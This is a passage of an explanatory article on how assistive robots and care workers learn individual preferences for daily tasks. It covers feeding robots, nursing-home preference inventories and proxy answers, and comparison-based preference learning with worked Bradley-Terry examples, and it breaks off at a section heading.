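# Learning how each person wants an assistive robot to do daily tasks

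## Why finishing the task is not enough

Physically assistive robots help people with limited movement do everyday things, such as eating a meal or fetching a plate from across the kitchen. Checking whether the robot finished the task is a sensible way to start judging it, since a robot that drops the food is no use. But a robot can finish the task and still serve the person badly, for reasons that often differ from one person to the next.

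A robot can put every clean mug into a cabinet without chipping one and still put them in the wrong place for the person it is helping. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* that one person may want mugs in a cabinet and another may want them by the kettle. If the robot uses the cabinet, the second person has to fetch a mug from there every time she makes tea, and if she cannot reach the cabinet, she cannot get a mug herself.

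A feeding robot might spear a piece of chicken and hold it steadily in front of someone who cannot lean forward to take it. Several commercial feeders of the past two decades relied on fixed movements. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, links those movements to dropped food and neck strain. For people who cannot move their necks at all, the robot has to bring the fork into the mouth.

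In the third case, a robot brings a person a plate on the side where they feel unsafe. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) aims to let robots act on feedback such as "I don't like it on my left side, it makes me feel unsafe." The paper adds that someone with a spinal cord injury may need the robot to approach more slowly and to keep further away to protect the wheelchair.

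### Whose standard

Eating, washing, dressing and using the toilet are activities of daily living. In health care, this term means the "fundamental skills required to independently care for oneself", an older definition quoted by Nanavati and colleagues. Someone who cannot do one of these activities alone depends on a robot or on a caregiver, who is called a care worker if paid. The person who receives help from either is the care recipient.

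These tasks happen every day, and most involve touching the body or putting something into it, so how the help is given matters a lot. One man with quadriplegia, who helped design Nanavati and colleagues' feeding system, for a long time let only his mother feed him. He was so uncomfortable with anyone else doing it that he would go without eating. A friend who took over his role in the project after he died put it more mildly, saying, "Sometimes people feed me, and I don't like how they're doing it." Neither person's discomfort seems to have come from a failure to get food to the mouth.

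A personal standard is one person's own idea of how a task should go, which other people may or may not share. A common preference is a view that most people hold. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, give two examples of robots violating a common preference. A robot handing over a pair of scissors may hold out the pointed end. A robot opening a cabinet may wrench the door and damage the hinge, perhaps without anyone noticing at the time. Both robots have followed their instructions. Guan and colleagues partly blame how researchers train and test robots, which typically rewards only reaching the stated goal. Instructions leave out most of what people want, so a robot trained this way learns to take shortcuts.

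A hard limit differs from both kinds of preference because no preference can change it. The Washington feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues aborts its movement if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, as it approaches the face. The threshold is 4 newtons for most other movements and far higher for picking up food, because a fork needs some force to pierce a piece of broccoli. Users can choose how far from the mouth the fork stops and how fast it approaches, but force is not among the settings listed for them in the paper. Someone chose the 1-newton threshold, and the software would accept a different one, but it is a hard limit because the diner does not get to choose it during a meal.

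### Three sets of outcomes

A robot could satisfy the instruction "put the clean mugs back" by leaving them in any of many places, including the cabinet, hooks, the counter by the kettle, the top of the refrigerator, or even a bathroom shelf. Most people would accept only some of these and would immediately rule out the bathroom.

Guan and colleagues formalize this by giving each task a set of goal states, meaning all the states of the world that meet the conditions in the instruction. A smaller set within it contains the states that also meet common human preferences, and any goal state outside that smaller set counts as undesirable. A "state" can include the history of how the robot got there, which matters for the cabinet because an open door can look the same whether the robot eased it or wrenched it open. They concede that nobody can list all the common preferences, since many are tacit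 and the range of household tasks has no clear end.

That scheme doesn't account for any particular person. To do so, it also needs the set of outcomes that this care recipient accepts. Often, but not always, this is a subset of the outcomes most people would accept. For example, most people would accept a mug being put in the cabinet or beside the kettle, and its owner prefers one of the two.

An owner who uses a wheelchair might keep her mugs on the seat of a kitchen chair because she can reach them there. Most visitors would take this for mess, and nearly everybody would accept a robot moving the mugs to the cabinet, but that would be the wrong place for her. Similarly, most diners would presumably want a robot's fork to stop a few centimetres short of their lips, but someone who cannot move their neck needs it to keep going. Some or even all of what one person accepts can therefore be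 unacceptable to most people.

There is some evidence that people distinguish between habit and convention when deciding where things go. Fashae and colleagues had 63 people arrange objects in pictured kitchens and living rooms, then rate statements about how they had decided. Some statements concerned habit ("I placed each item based on my everyday routine") and others convention ("I placed items where most people would expect to find them"). The answers supported treating the two as distinct. Because participants dragged objects around a screen and did not have to live with the result, the study cannot show how much habit and convention differ in a real home, especially the home of someone whose reach or grip is unusual. It does suggest that a robot relying only on convention leaves out a reason people recognise in their own choices. Fashae and colleagues complain that most tidying robots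 work towards a single universal idea of a good arrangement.

The order in which a robot checks outcomes therefore matters. If it first discards every outcome that most people would dislike, and then lets the care recipient choose from what remains, she can no longer choose the mugs on the chair or the fork that enters the mouth. For many people this filter would do no harm, but it fails those whose bodies or homes differ most from the average, who are also the people most likely to need the robot.

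A personal standard is hard to write down for two further reasons. First, a person's preferences may depend on each other. Shankar and colleagues describe a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. Asking about speed and sound separately would lead to the fast, silent robot that this person dislikes. Second, what a person wants can change during the task. Nanavati and colleagues worked with the first of their two co-designers to list ways a meal can depart from plan, one of which is that the user no longer wants the bite. Delivering the food is then unacceptable, however gently the robot does it, even though the instruction to deliver it still stands.

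### The robots and the people who use them

Users of physically assistive robots include people with spinal cord injuries, people who have had strokes, and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. Their abilities vary considerably. Of the five outside participants who ate a meal with the Washington robot, three could never feed themselves and two sometimes could. The potential need is large. Nanavati and colleagues cite a figure of 1.8 million Americans who needed help eating in 2010 because of a disability.

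People have tried unusual ways to meet that need since the 1970s, when researchers trained capuchin monkeys to feed people. A pedal-controlled spoon, sold as the Winsford Feeder, was developed in the same decade. The user filled the spoon by pushing food with a rod attached to the head.

Its descendants are small arms that sit on a table and carry food from a dish to the mouth. Two of them are still sold, the Obi for about $8,625 and the Neater Eater for about $6,500. Neither detects the diner's face, according to a comparison by Nanavati and colleagues, but both let the user adjust the movement and stop it. Wheelchair-mounted arms cost far more, around $50,000 for the research systems in the same comparison, but they include cameras and software that can find a mouth and plan a path around obstacles. The Washington robot is one of these, though it can also stand on a hospital table on days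 when its user stays in bed.

Mobile manipulators put an arm on a wheeled base so the robot can fetch things. Those that researchers have used for feeding range from about $18,000 to $400,000. Shankar and colleagues showed ten adults with paralysis videos of one, Hello Robot's Stretch 3, fetching items in a kitchen. The robot drove itself, but a hidden human operator controlled the arm. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes its successor, Stretch 4, which a university laboratory runs in the home of a disabled couple in New Hampshire. Several times a day it rolls out to lead the husband, who has dementia, through an exercise video, or to remind him to eat lunch or drink water. These prompts are useful help with daily living, but he still feeds himself.

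The newest home robots at the end of 2026 are humanoids, robots with a roughly human build, and they do housework. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August that Tau Robotics hires out humanoids in San Francisco at $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. 1X asks $20,000 for early access to its humanoid, NEO. According to The Robot Report, the things NEO would do from its first day include opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights. 1X's product page, *NEO*, offers "basic autonomy" at delivery and a remote human expert for chores the robot does not know. The expert may be doing much of the work. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as already on sale but controlled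 by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. NEO's hands are good, with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

Other makers are at an earlier stage. Morgan (2026), in *Forget the LG CLOiD*, reported that Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders in July for an $8,000 laundry-folding robot. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported in October that Tesla had started building its Optimus humanoid and could ship it to customers in 2027. Laundry remains difficult enough that a robot folding a single towel was still news on 3 December (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). Physical care is further off. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* noted that helping older or disabled people is an eventual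 goal for NEO, and 1X admits that it is still refining such uses. ABC News warned that a humanoid that trips could injure someone who cannot get out of its way. A remote operator doesn't solve the problem of personal standards either, because the operator knows no better than the software where a household keeps its mugs.

### Two places to look for the standard

Designers can try to have the robot learn the standard from the individual by asking questions, watching what the person does, or changing course when the person objects partway through. Good caregivers already do all of this, and some have professional methods for it. But it takes effort from care recipients. They may tire quickly or find it hard to speak or press a button, and some cannot answer at all.

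The alternative is to apply a general judgment about how such tasks should be done. Guan and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text and answer in text. They used the models as behaviour critics, which watch a robot perform a task and comment on what it did wrong. Such a critic needs no input from the care recipient, and it could flag scissors held out point first even if nobody had written a rule about scissors. But it would probably also flag the robot for putting the mugs on the kitchen chair, unless its input mentioned the wheelchair.

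## How care workers ask, and who answers when the person cannot

Care workers often have only a few days to learn a stranger's standards and must then pass them on to colleagues who have never met the person. Some nursing homes use a structured interview called the Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI). Researchers at the Polisher Research Institute in the United States first wrote it for older people who receive care at home and later adapted it for nursing homes. Roes and Van Haitsma (2021), in *Variety of Identifying and Assessing Preferences of Everyday Living of Older Adults*, call it the most sophisticated instrument for assessing these preferences, though Van Haitsma is one of its developers.

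### Seventy-two questions

The nursing home version has 72 main questions about ordinary matters. Stacke, Bergmann and colleagues translated it into German. Their paper, *Preferences for everyday living inventory (PELI)*, gives examples of the questions, such as how important it is to the person to choose the name they are greeted by, to choose how to care for their mouth, or to be involved in cooking. The inventory's developers tested the wording on 70 nursing home residents, watching for questions that people hesitated over or misunderstood. According to *Cognitive interviewing*, they then rewrote more than a quarter of the items in language that residents themselves use.

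The resident picks one of four answers, from "very important" to "not important at all". A fifth answer, "Important, but can't do", covers things the resident is no longer able to do or the home does not offer. Without it, a woman who has lost her sight might say that reading no longer matters to her, and the staff would stop bringing her books even though she would have liked someone to read them aloud.

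If the resident says something is important, even if she can't do it, the interviewer asks more detailed questions about it. The inventory comes closest to a personal standard in these follow-ups, but there isn't much time for them. *Honoring Nursing Home Resident Preferences for Recreational Activities to Advance Person-Centered Care* puts the whole interview at 30 to 45 minutes, which works out to about half a minute per item.

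Staff can check whether the home acts on the answers by going back to ask residents or by looking at records. A 2013 toolkit for American nursing homes took 16 preferences and added questions about how satisfied residents were with the way the home was meeting them. *Honoring Nursing Home Resident Preferences* describes a program that uses records, the Preference Match Tracker, which compares what residents said they liked with the activities they attended. A resident's report shows a preferred activity in green if she attended it at least twice in a month, yellow if she attended once, and red if she never did.

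The tracker gave staff something to act on, but it can only count what staff write down. Its developers dropped five questions, including one about listening to the radio, because staff could not easily record whether the activity had happened. Attendance is also a poor measure of satisfaction, since a resident whom staff wheel into two concerts gets a green mark even if she disliked both. Similarly, a robot's log of completed tasks would not show whether the person was satisfied with how they were done.

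For people who find it hard to speak or to follow a spoken question, researchers have paired the questions with photographs. In *Examining Face Validity of Visual Stimuli Used in Preference Assessments*, Burshnic-Neal, Knollman-Porter and colleagues (2022) checked whether older adults thought the pictures matched the questions. Roes and Van Haitsma report that the older adults had views on image quality and on the context in each picture. They also had views on the diversity of the people shown and on whether the scene looked relevant to long-term care. Their interest in context makes sense because a photograph of a bath has to show a particular tub and helper, and a resident who shakes her head may be objecting to the tub rather than to the bath.

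Federal rules also require American nursing homes to ask a much shorter set of 16 questions about preferences, as part of a standard assessment of residents called the Minimum Data Set. Half are about daily care, such as choosing clothes, a bedtime, or a shower over a bath, and half are about activities such as music, pets and keeping up with the news. The answers use the same scale of importance. But the assessment does not cover whether the home has fulfilled the preferences, so a home can complete it correctly without changing anything. Ohio's Medicaid department went beyond the federal minimum by making the PELI one of five indicators in a pay-for-performance scheme, according to Preference Based Living's *Communicating Nursing Home Resident Important Preferences Across Care Team Members*.

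### Nearly everything is important

Residents tend to say that most things matter to them. *Identifying Opportunities to Optimize Person-Centered Care in Long-Term Care* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 27 residents, or relatives answering for them, over more than 70 sessions. Respondents rated 84% of the preferences as important and said the home rarely or never met 42% of them. The sample was small, but *Important Care and Activity Preferences in a Nationally Representative Sample* (Roberts, Gilmore-Bykovskyi and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in federal data on 244,718 residents, the majority of whom rated all 16 items important. A care worker with 15 minutes to get someone up, washed and dressed can't tell from such answers which preferences to protect when time runs short.

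This is partly because the format lets a resident give every item the top rating. Ludlow, Churruca and colleagues (2021), in *Aged care residents' prioritization of care*, instead gave 38 residents of Australian care homes 34 cards, each naming one aspect of care, such as privacy, skin care or a choice of meals. The residents first sorted the cards into three piles, then laid them out on a grid running from −4 (least important) to +4 (most important). The grid has a fixed number of spaces at each level, so placing one card at the top means placing another lower. Residents explained their choices aloud as they went, and half of the sessions took 40 minutes or less.

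Residents ranked their priorities differently. Ludlow and colleagues found four broad viewpoints, including one in which spiritual activities came first and another in which the call bell and quick medical help did. Seven of the 38 residents did not clearly fit any of the four.

Residents who shared one of the viewpoints placed choice of clothing at −3, a low position on the grid. Some were indifferent to choices of this kind, but others ranked them low because they were satisfied with the choice they already had. If a robot took −3 as permission to pick the clothes itself, it would take that choice away from the residents who were satisfied with it.

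Knowing which group a person belongs to doesn't replace asking them what they want. *Patterns of preference importance ratings among African-American and White nursing home residents* (Hicks, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) compared PELI answers from 317 residents. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 46 of the 72 items, and African-American residents gave higher ratings on the other 26. Chance alone would produce about four differences at the usual 5% threshold, so race does seem to predict how strongly people feel about some topics. That is a reason to ask about those topics, but it doesn't tell a care worker which name to use or how to clean someone's teeth. People within each group can also disagree even when the group averages match. Roberts, Li and colleagues found that the specific preferences of their 27 residents were highly individual, even though nearly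 everyone called the same broad topics important.

Health affects the ratings too. In the federal data, residents with possible depression or cognitive impairment were less likely to rate things as important. A depressed man who says he doesn't care when he goes to bed may not be expressing a view about bedtime, so it would be wise to ask him again when his mood lifts.

Preferences may also depend on the care setting. Most of this research took place in nursing homes, but many assistive robots will work in private homes. In *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021) tried the German PELI on 48 people. Body care stood out in nursing homes, while people receiving care at home also stressed social contact and eating and drinking.

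### "It depends"

A preference is useful to the next caregiver only if the person still holds it. Several teams have tested this by asking the same people the same questions twice. In *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, Van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues questioned 37 nursing home residents twice, a week apart, and did the same with 50 university students for comparison. The residents gave exactly the same answer on the four-point scale 65.9% of the time. Agreement rises to 87.3% if answers are grouped into important and not important. Preferences about personal care were more stable than those about leisure, which is encouraging for anyone designing a robot to wash or dress people. *Preference consistency* reports 66% exact agreement after five to seven days among residents of ordinary nursing homes, but only 56% among residents of homes for veterans.

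Agreement falls a little over three months. *The Change in Nursing Home Residents' Preferences Over Time* (2018) followed 255 residents of 28 homes and found 59% exact agreement, or 82% when it grouped answers only as important or unimportant. It concludes that staff can use a care plan for three months "with confidence".

The 82% average seems to overstate stability a bit. If nine in ten residents call something important, two residents picked at random will give matching answers 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Sixteen of the 72 preferences in the study were at least that popular. Chance agreement is lower on the less popular items, so the average does reflect some real stability, but part of it comes from how readily people say yes. The figure for exact agreement is harder to dismiss, because about four answers in ten had moved by at least one step.

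Some of that movement must be noise, since few people draw a fixed line between "very" and "somewhat" important. But residents also gave reasons for it. In *It Depends*, Heid, Eshraghi and colleagues (2016) went back over interviews with 39 residents who had no trouble understanding the questions, and sorted what they said into 27 themes. Some reasons were personal, such as what the resident could do that day or what else she had planned. Others concerned the home's timetable and rules, or who would be there and how they behaved. The rest were broader circumstances, including the weather, the news and special occasions.

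A resident who says in May that going outdoors is very important, and in January that it is not, may have wanted all along to go out when it is warm. A rating doesn't record that condition, and averaging her two answers would give "somewhat important", which is wrong in both months. Heid and colleagues recommend that staff regularly reassess the circumstances along with the preferences. Nobody could do this completely with 27 themes to track, but staff can keep asking. A nurse in *Promoting resident thriving in nursing homes* describes asking residents when they arrive "and throughout their stages", and writing down both what they like and what upsets them.

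Moving into a care home can change what a person says she wants. Roberts, Li and colleagues found that 94% of residents' current preferences differed from those before admission, and residents described adapting their wishes to what the home offered. A daughter's account of how her mother always lived may therefore be out of date. The mother's own answers, even if consistent, may partly reflect what she has settled for, and they might change if a robot or an extra care worker made more things possible.

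### When someone else answers

If a resident can't answer the Minimum Data Set questions, staff ask a relative, or answer from their own observation if there is no relative to ask. Anyone who answers for a resident is a proxy. Most residents in the studies did not need one. Kunicki, Madrigal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Resident, Proxy, and Staff Respondents for Nursing Home Residents' Preferences*, studied 16,111 American veterans who had gone to a nursing facility after treatment for heart failure. Of these, 95% answered for themselves, while relatives or other proxies answered for 3% and staff for 2%. In the home that piloted the Preference Match Tracker, relatives or staff answered for 11 residents. The researchers left out another 17 residents who could not answer because no proxy could be found for them.

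One resident in the pilot shows what a proxy can contribute. Isabelle, who was 83 and had dementia and delusions, could no longer answer questions about what she liked. Her family said that following the news and doing things in groups were very important to her, that religious services were somewhat important, and that reading home and garden magazines was important but too hard for her. Large groups were a problem because her restlessness upset the others. So the staff found her a small group that discussed old news clippings, the home's rabbi visited her alone each week, and a volunteer read to her from her own back issues. Staff thought she became calmer. This is one case with no comparison, but staff could hardly have learned about the magazines by watching her.

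A person who needs a proxy may later be able to answer for themselves. In *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion of Nursing Home Resident Care*, Block and Roberts (2025) found 357,321 residents with two preference assessments in the 2019 federal data. For 40,799 of them, about one in nine, a different kind of respondent answered the second time. Often the resident had stopped answering and a relative (31.8% of the changes) or a member of staff (14%) had taken over. But the resident took over from a relative in 21.8% of the changes and from staff in 12%, a total of close to 13,800 people. Nearly half of those who took over from a relative had dementia.

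Staff who stop asking after one failed interview would miss all of these people, and so would a robot that permanently recorded someone as unable to answer. Block and Roberts also found that the preferences reported as important varied with who reported them. If a woman's record shows her losing interest in music between March and June, the only change may be that her son filled in the form in June. Staff or robots that keep these records should therefore note who gave each answer and when.

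*Do Family Proxies Get It Right?* tests how well relatives predict residents' answers, using 85 pairs of a resident and a relative who each rated the 72 PELI items. The average ratings differed significantly on only 12 items, but averages can match even when individual relatives are wrong, because ratings that are too high offset ratings that are too low. Within the pairs, exact agreement was poor and improved only after the researchers reduced the answers to important or unimportant. Relatives also tended to underrate how much residents cared about activities that involve personal growth. This gap was associated with the resident's hearing loss and with how open the relative believed the resident to be. Hearing loss makes conversation harder, so perhaps these relatives had heard less about what the resident still wanted to try.

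The gap can also last. Wilkins and Okereke (2020), in *Evaluating everyday preferences assessment over time between people with cognitive impairment*, gave a 55-item version of the inventory to 44 people with cognitive impairment and, separately, to the relatives or others who cared for them, then repeated it about a year later. The two groups disagreed both times about social matters, such as seeing family or meeting new people, so living alongside someone does not necessarily correct a mistaken idea of what they want. The study also weakens the case for asking a relative instead of the person, because the answers from people with an impairment, like those from their carers, stayed fairly consistent over the year. It offers little evidence about severe dementia, since everyone in it could complete the inventory.

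The evidence on staff is less direct. Kunicki and colleagues found that staff were less likely than residents to call any of the preferences important, whereas relatives and other proxies sometimes overstated and sometimes understated their importance. But the staff answered for different residents, who were probably more unwell and may have cared less about some things. A fair test has to ask the resident and the proxy the same questions about the resident. Stacke and colleagues planned one for their German pilot, mainly with relatives. If no relative was available, the care worker who knew the resident best could stand in, unless that worker had conducted the resident's interview and so already heard the answers.

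A larger body of research compares residents with proxies on quality of life, which measures how good someone's life is rather than what they want. Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, asked 63 relatives to rate a resident's quality of life twice, once from their own point of view and once as they thought the resident would. Answering as the resident would raised agreement with the residents from 0.51 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Relatives gave lower ratings than residents either way. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, found a weak correlation of 0.35 between staff and relatives' ratings. In interviews, staff tended to judge the care they were giving, while relatives compared the person with who they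 used to be.

This evidence suggests that proxies answer from their own point of view unless someone asks them not to, though it doesn't measure how well they know which cup someone likes. Asking a relative "what would she say?" takes little effort, even if the gain is small. A proxy's answer is best treated as a first guess. If the person turns away from the cup, her refusal is better evidence about the cup than what her son wrote on a form.

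### From what to how

Even perfect ratings would leave a caregiver with much to learn. If a resident tells an interviewer that choosing her clothes is very important, the care worker knows to ask what she wants to wear. He still doesn't know which arm goes into the sleeve first, whether she sits or stands, or that she can do up the buttons herself if nobody hurries her. A human can work out some of this while helping her, but a robot has to choose which arm to start with before it moves.

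One of the Australian residents made the same point about privacy, which she and others ranked near the top of the grid. Some staff knocked on her door but then walked in without waiting, sometimes when she wasn't dressed. A high rating for privacy would not have helped, because a care worker who knocks may well believe he is respecting it. The staff needed to know that she wanted them to wait for an answer.

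Occupational therapists help people carry out daily activities despite illness, injury or disability, so they ask how the person does an activity and what gets in the way. A common tool for this is the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, which Mary Law and colleagues published in 1990. The therapist asks the client to go through a typical day, covering self-care, work and leisure, and to name the activities that are causing difficulty, with no fixed list to choose from. The client rates the importance of each activity from 1 to 10 and chooses up to five to work on. The client then rates, out of 10, how well they perform each chosen activity now and how satisfied they are with that performance.

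The therapist averages each set of ratings. If a client scores satisfaction at 2, 3 and 4 for dressing, cooking and getting into the shower, the average is 3. After some weeks of therapy, the client rates the same activities again. If the scores are now 6, 5 and 4, the average has risen to 5. Therapists commonly treat a change of two points or more as meaningful to the client. It makes sense to rate performance and satisfaction separately because, in any assistive task, a person can think the task is done well and still dislike how it is done. For example, a man may judge that he now dresses himself well but dislike having to do it lying on the bed.

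The reason a person does something a certain way is often the most useful thing to learn, and it comes out in the conversation around the scores, which don't record it. Imagine a woman who always dresses sitting on the left side of her bed. If the therapist asks why, she may say she holds on to a rail on that side. When she moves to a room where the rail is on the right, a caregiver who knows this will seat her on the right, but one who has only "left side of bed" in the notes will seat her where she has nothing to hold. Similarly, the wheelchair user who keeps her mugs on a kitchen chair might do as well with any other surface within her reach. Knowing the reasons lets a caregiver handle situations nobody asked about, which is probably why one group of robot designers has based a language-model system on occupational therapy.

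This kind of interview requires a trained therapist and a client who can look back over a day and rate it numerically. Few homes could repeat it every time a resident's needs changed.

### Passing it on

What one care worker learns about a person often doesn't reach the next. In a preliminary study for the German PELI, researchers asked care workers to read out the preferences in the nursing records of selected clients. The records contained only a few, and covered even those poorly. Scripps Gerontology Center's *Preferences for Activity and Leisure (PAL) Cards* (2018) gives two reasons why such knowledge isn't passed on in American homes. The staff who do the hands-on care may have limited access to the electronic records, and many of them soon leave. Some knowledge is never recorded at all. The nursing association AAPACN warns managers about the experienced aide who tells newcomers that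 she knows how to handle Mr. Smith when he gets upset and will deal with it. Perhaps Mr. Smith just dislikes baths and would be happy with a washcloth at the sink, but on the aide's day off, staff who don't know this will give him a bath.

One remedy is to keep the information near the person. Scripps, part of Miami University in Ohio, worked with a retirement community to turn each resident's PELI answers into a laminated card. With the resident's permission, staff fix it to the wheelchair, walker or door (Miami University, 2019). Residents said they liked their cards and that the cards were accurate. But the cards cover background and leisure interests, and are mainly meant to start conversations. Because every visitor can read them, they are poorly suited to private details such as how someone wants help on the toilet.

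The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, offers a more private format in "This is me", a leaflet for people with dementia and others who may have trouble explaining themselves. The person fills it in, alone or with someone who knows them well, and it goes with them into hospital or a care home. It has spaces for the name they like to go by, their routines, what worries and calms them, sleep, eating and drinking, and personal care. The answers are in free text, so they can include details that an importance rating can't record, such as that the person washes their own face first and wants the towel warm.

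Free text also misses things, because people write down only what occurs to them. Someone who has put her left arm into her sleeve first for seventy years may never have noticed it, and her husband may not have either, though both would probably notice if a stranger started with the right. A leaflet also goes out of date, and it helps only if the person on shift reads it.

When the notes don't convey what residents prefer, residents tell staff themselves. For *Residents' Perspectives on Preferences*, Block, Madrigal and Roberts (2024) interviewed 11 nursing home residents about how they got what they wanted. The residents described explaining their preferences to each new member of staff, relying on family, and going to someone more senior when a request got nowhere. Some voiced strong wishes, while others left things to the staff or weren't sure what they preferred. The interviews also showed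 the importance of consistent staffing and of building relationships with staff.

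## How robots ask, and what they remember

A robot that stays in one home can store what it learns, so it could spare its user from explaining her preferences to every new care worker. Robotics researchers often teach robots these preferences through pairwise comparison, showing a person two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. She doesn't have to describe what she wants or give it a score, and someone who cannot speak could answer by looking at one of two pictures. But each answer gives the robot little information, so much recent research focuses on asking fewer questions or letting people say what they want in their own words.

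### Turning choices into weights

Suppose a robot brings a plate to a woman in a wheelchair. Its designers describe each way of approaching her by a few measurable quantities, called features, such as how fast the robot moves and how far away it stops. They then assume that she gives each feature a certain weight, and that her overall score for an approach is a weighted sum:

score = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on distance × distance)

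The robot can measure speed and distance, but the weights she gives them are unknown. A large positive weight on distance would mean she wants plenty of space, and a negative weight on speed would mean she prefers a slow robot.

People don't always choose the option they would score higher, since they get distracted or hardly care about the difference. Designers usually allow for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person chooses A over B as

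P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two scores matters. With no gap, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% if it scores two points higher, and 95% for three. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with a player's strength in place of the score.

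The robot learns the weights by using the formula in reverse. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible for this woman, and the robot first gives each a 50% chance. It then shows her two approaches. Approach A is fast and ends close to her (speed 1, distance 0), and approach B is slow and ends further back (speed 0, distance 1).

| Possible weights | Score of A | Score of B | Chance she picks B |
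|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wants speed (speed 3, distance 1) | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Mostly wants space (speed 1, distance 2) | 1 | 2 | 73% |

She picks B. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the starting chance of each preference by the chance that someone with that preference would pick B, which gives 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for speed and 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 for space. Dividing each by their total gives a 14% chance that she mostly wants speed and an 86% chance that she mostly wants space. If she picked the slow, distant approach again on a similar pair, the chance that she mostly wants space would rise to 97%. Real systems make the same calculation over a large sample of possible weights.

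### Choosing the next question

A robot that picks pairs at random will waste many questions on choices it could have predicted. Active methods work out which question would be most useful, then ask it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a rule of picking the question that would eliminate the most possibilities can lead to useless questions. In its example, a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether she would like 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but she can't tell the difference, so her answer is worthless. The paper also proves that under one popular version of this rule, no question can score higher than a choice between two identical movements.

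Their alternative is to choose questions by information gain:

value of a question = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's uncertainty when answering

Both uncertainties are high for 4.9 against 5.1, so the value is close to zero. The best questions are ones the person can answer easily, whatever she wants, but whose answers the robot cannot predict. Participants taught two simulated robots and a real one, answering 15 questions chosen by each rule, and found the information-gain questions easier on every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

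Bıyık and colleagues add a rule for when the robot should stop asking questions. Designers give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops once no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty. If a care recipient tires quickly, designers could set the penalties higher.

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). The question about the plate yields only about 0.3 bits, because the woman might pick either approach whichever set of weights is hers. A demonstration contains much more information, and the same paper proves that a robot learns most efficiently if it starts with demonstrations and then asks questions to refine what it has learned.

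Demonstrations are a poor fit for many care recipients, though. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports an average physical demand of 3.8 for people answering comparisons, against 31.7 for an earlier group who guided a robot arm by hand. Someone with paralysis may not be able to guide the arm. People can also want a task done differently from how they do it themselves. The 2020 paper cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Similarly, a woman who used to rush plates to the table might still want a robot to go slowly.

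Two newer methods get useful results from very few questions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varies the scene as well as the robot's movement. If no laptop is near the robot's path, the person's answers can't show whether they mind coffee passing over one. CRED samples several possible sets of weights, plans the best movement under each, and looks for the most informative pair of movements. It repeats this with the objects in different places and asks about the best pair it finds. After each of 25 participants had answered six questions, the learned scores had a median correlation with the correct ones of 0.97 for carrying coffee over a table and 0.78 for a delivery robot's route.

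Merker and colleagues have the robot tell the person what it is unsure about, such as how close it may come, before showing two options. With this explanation, 12 participants taught the robot more accurately in ten questions and found the questions easier. They did not reliably prefer the explained questions overall, and some disliked having to focus on a single feature when they wanted to balance several.

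Many people could tolerate six or ten questions, but these figures probably make the methods look better than they are. Researchers in both studies told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that there would be a correct answer to check the results against. It's easier to apply a rule that someone has just given you than to work out whether you mind a robot on your left. The participants were also young, with average ages of 24 and 27, and neither study specifically recruited people with disabilities.

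### What a weighted sum leaves out

Asking more questions won't help if the formula cannot represent the person's preferences. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* describes a user who likes speed and silence separately but not together. If both have positive weights, a robot that is both fast and silent always gets the highest score of the four combinations.

Designers can fix this by adding a third feature, "fast and silent at once", with a large negative weight. In principle they can add any feature, so the weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks, but someone has to think of the right feature first. Ten yes-or-no features make 45 pairs that might interact this way, not counting groups of three.

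This user could rank all four combinations without contradicting herself: fast and talkative first, then slow and silent, then slow and talkative, and fast and silent last. Shankar and colleagues nonetheless offer her as an example of someone whose preferences don't fit a consistent order. The apparent inconsistency comes from adding up the features. One method that avoids this is label ranking, which treats every comparison as a separate fact and assumes nothing about how features combine or whether choices are consistent. However, the robot then has to ask about every pair, and eighteen ways of configuring it make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs.

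### Ten people with paralysis

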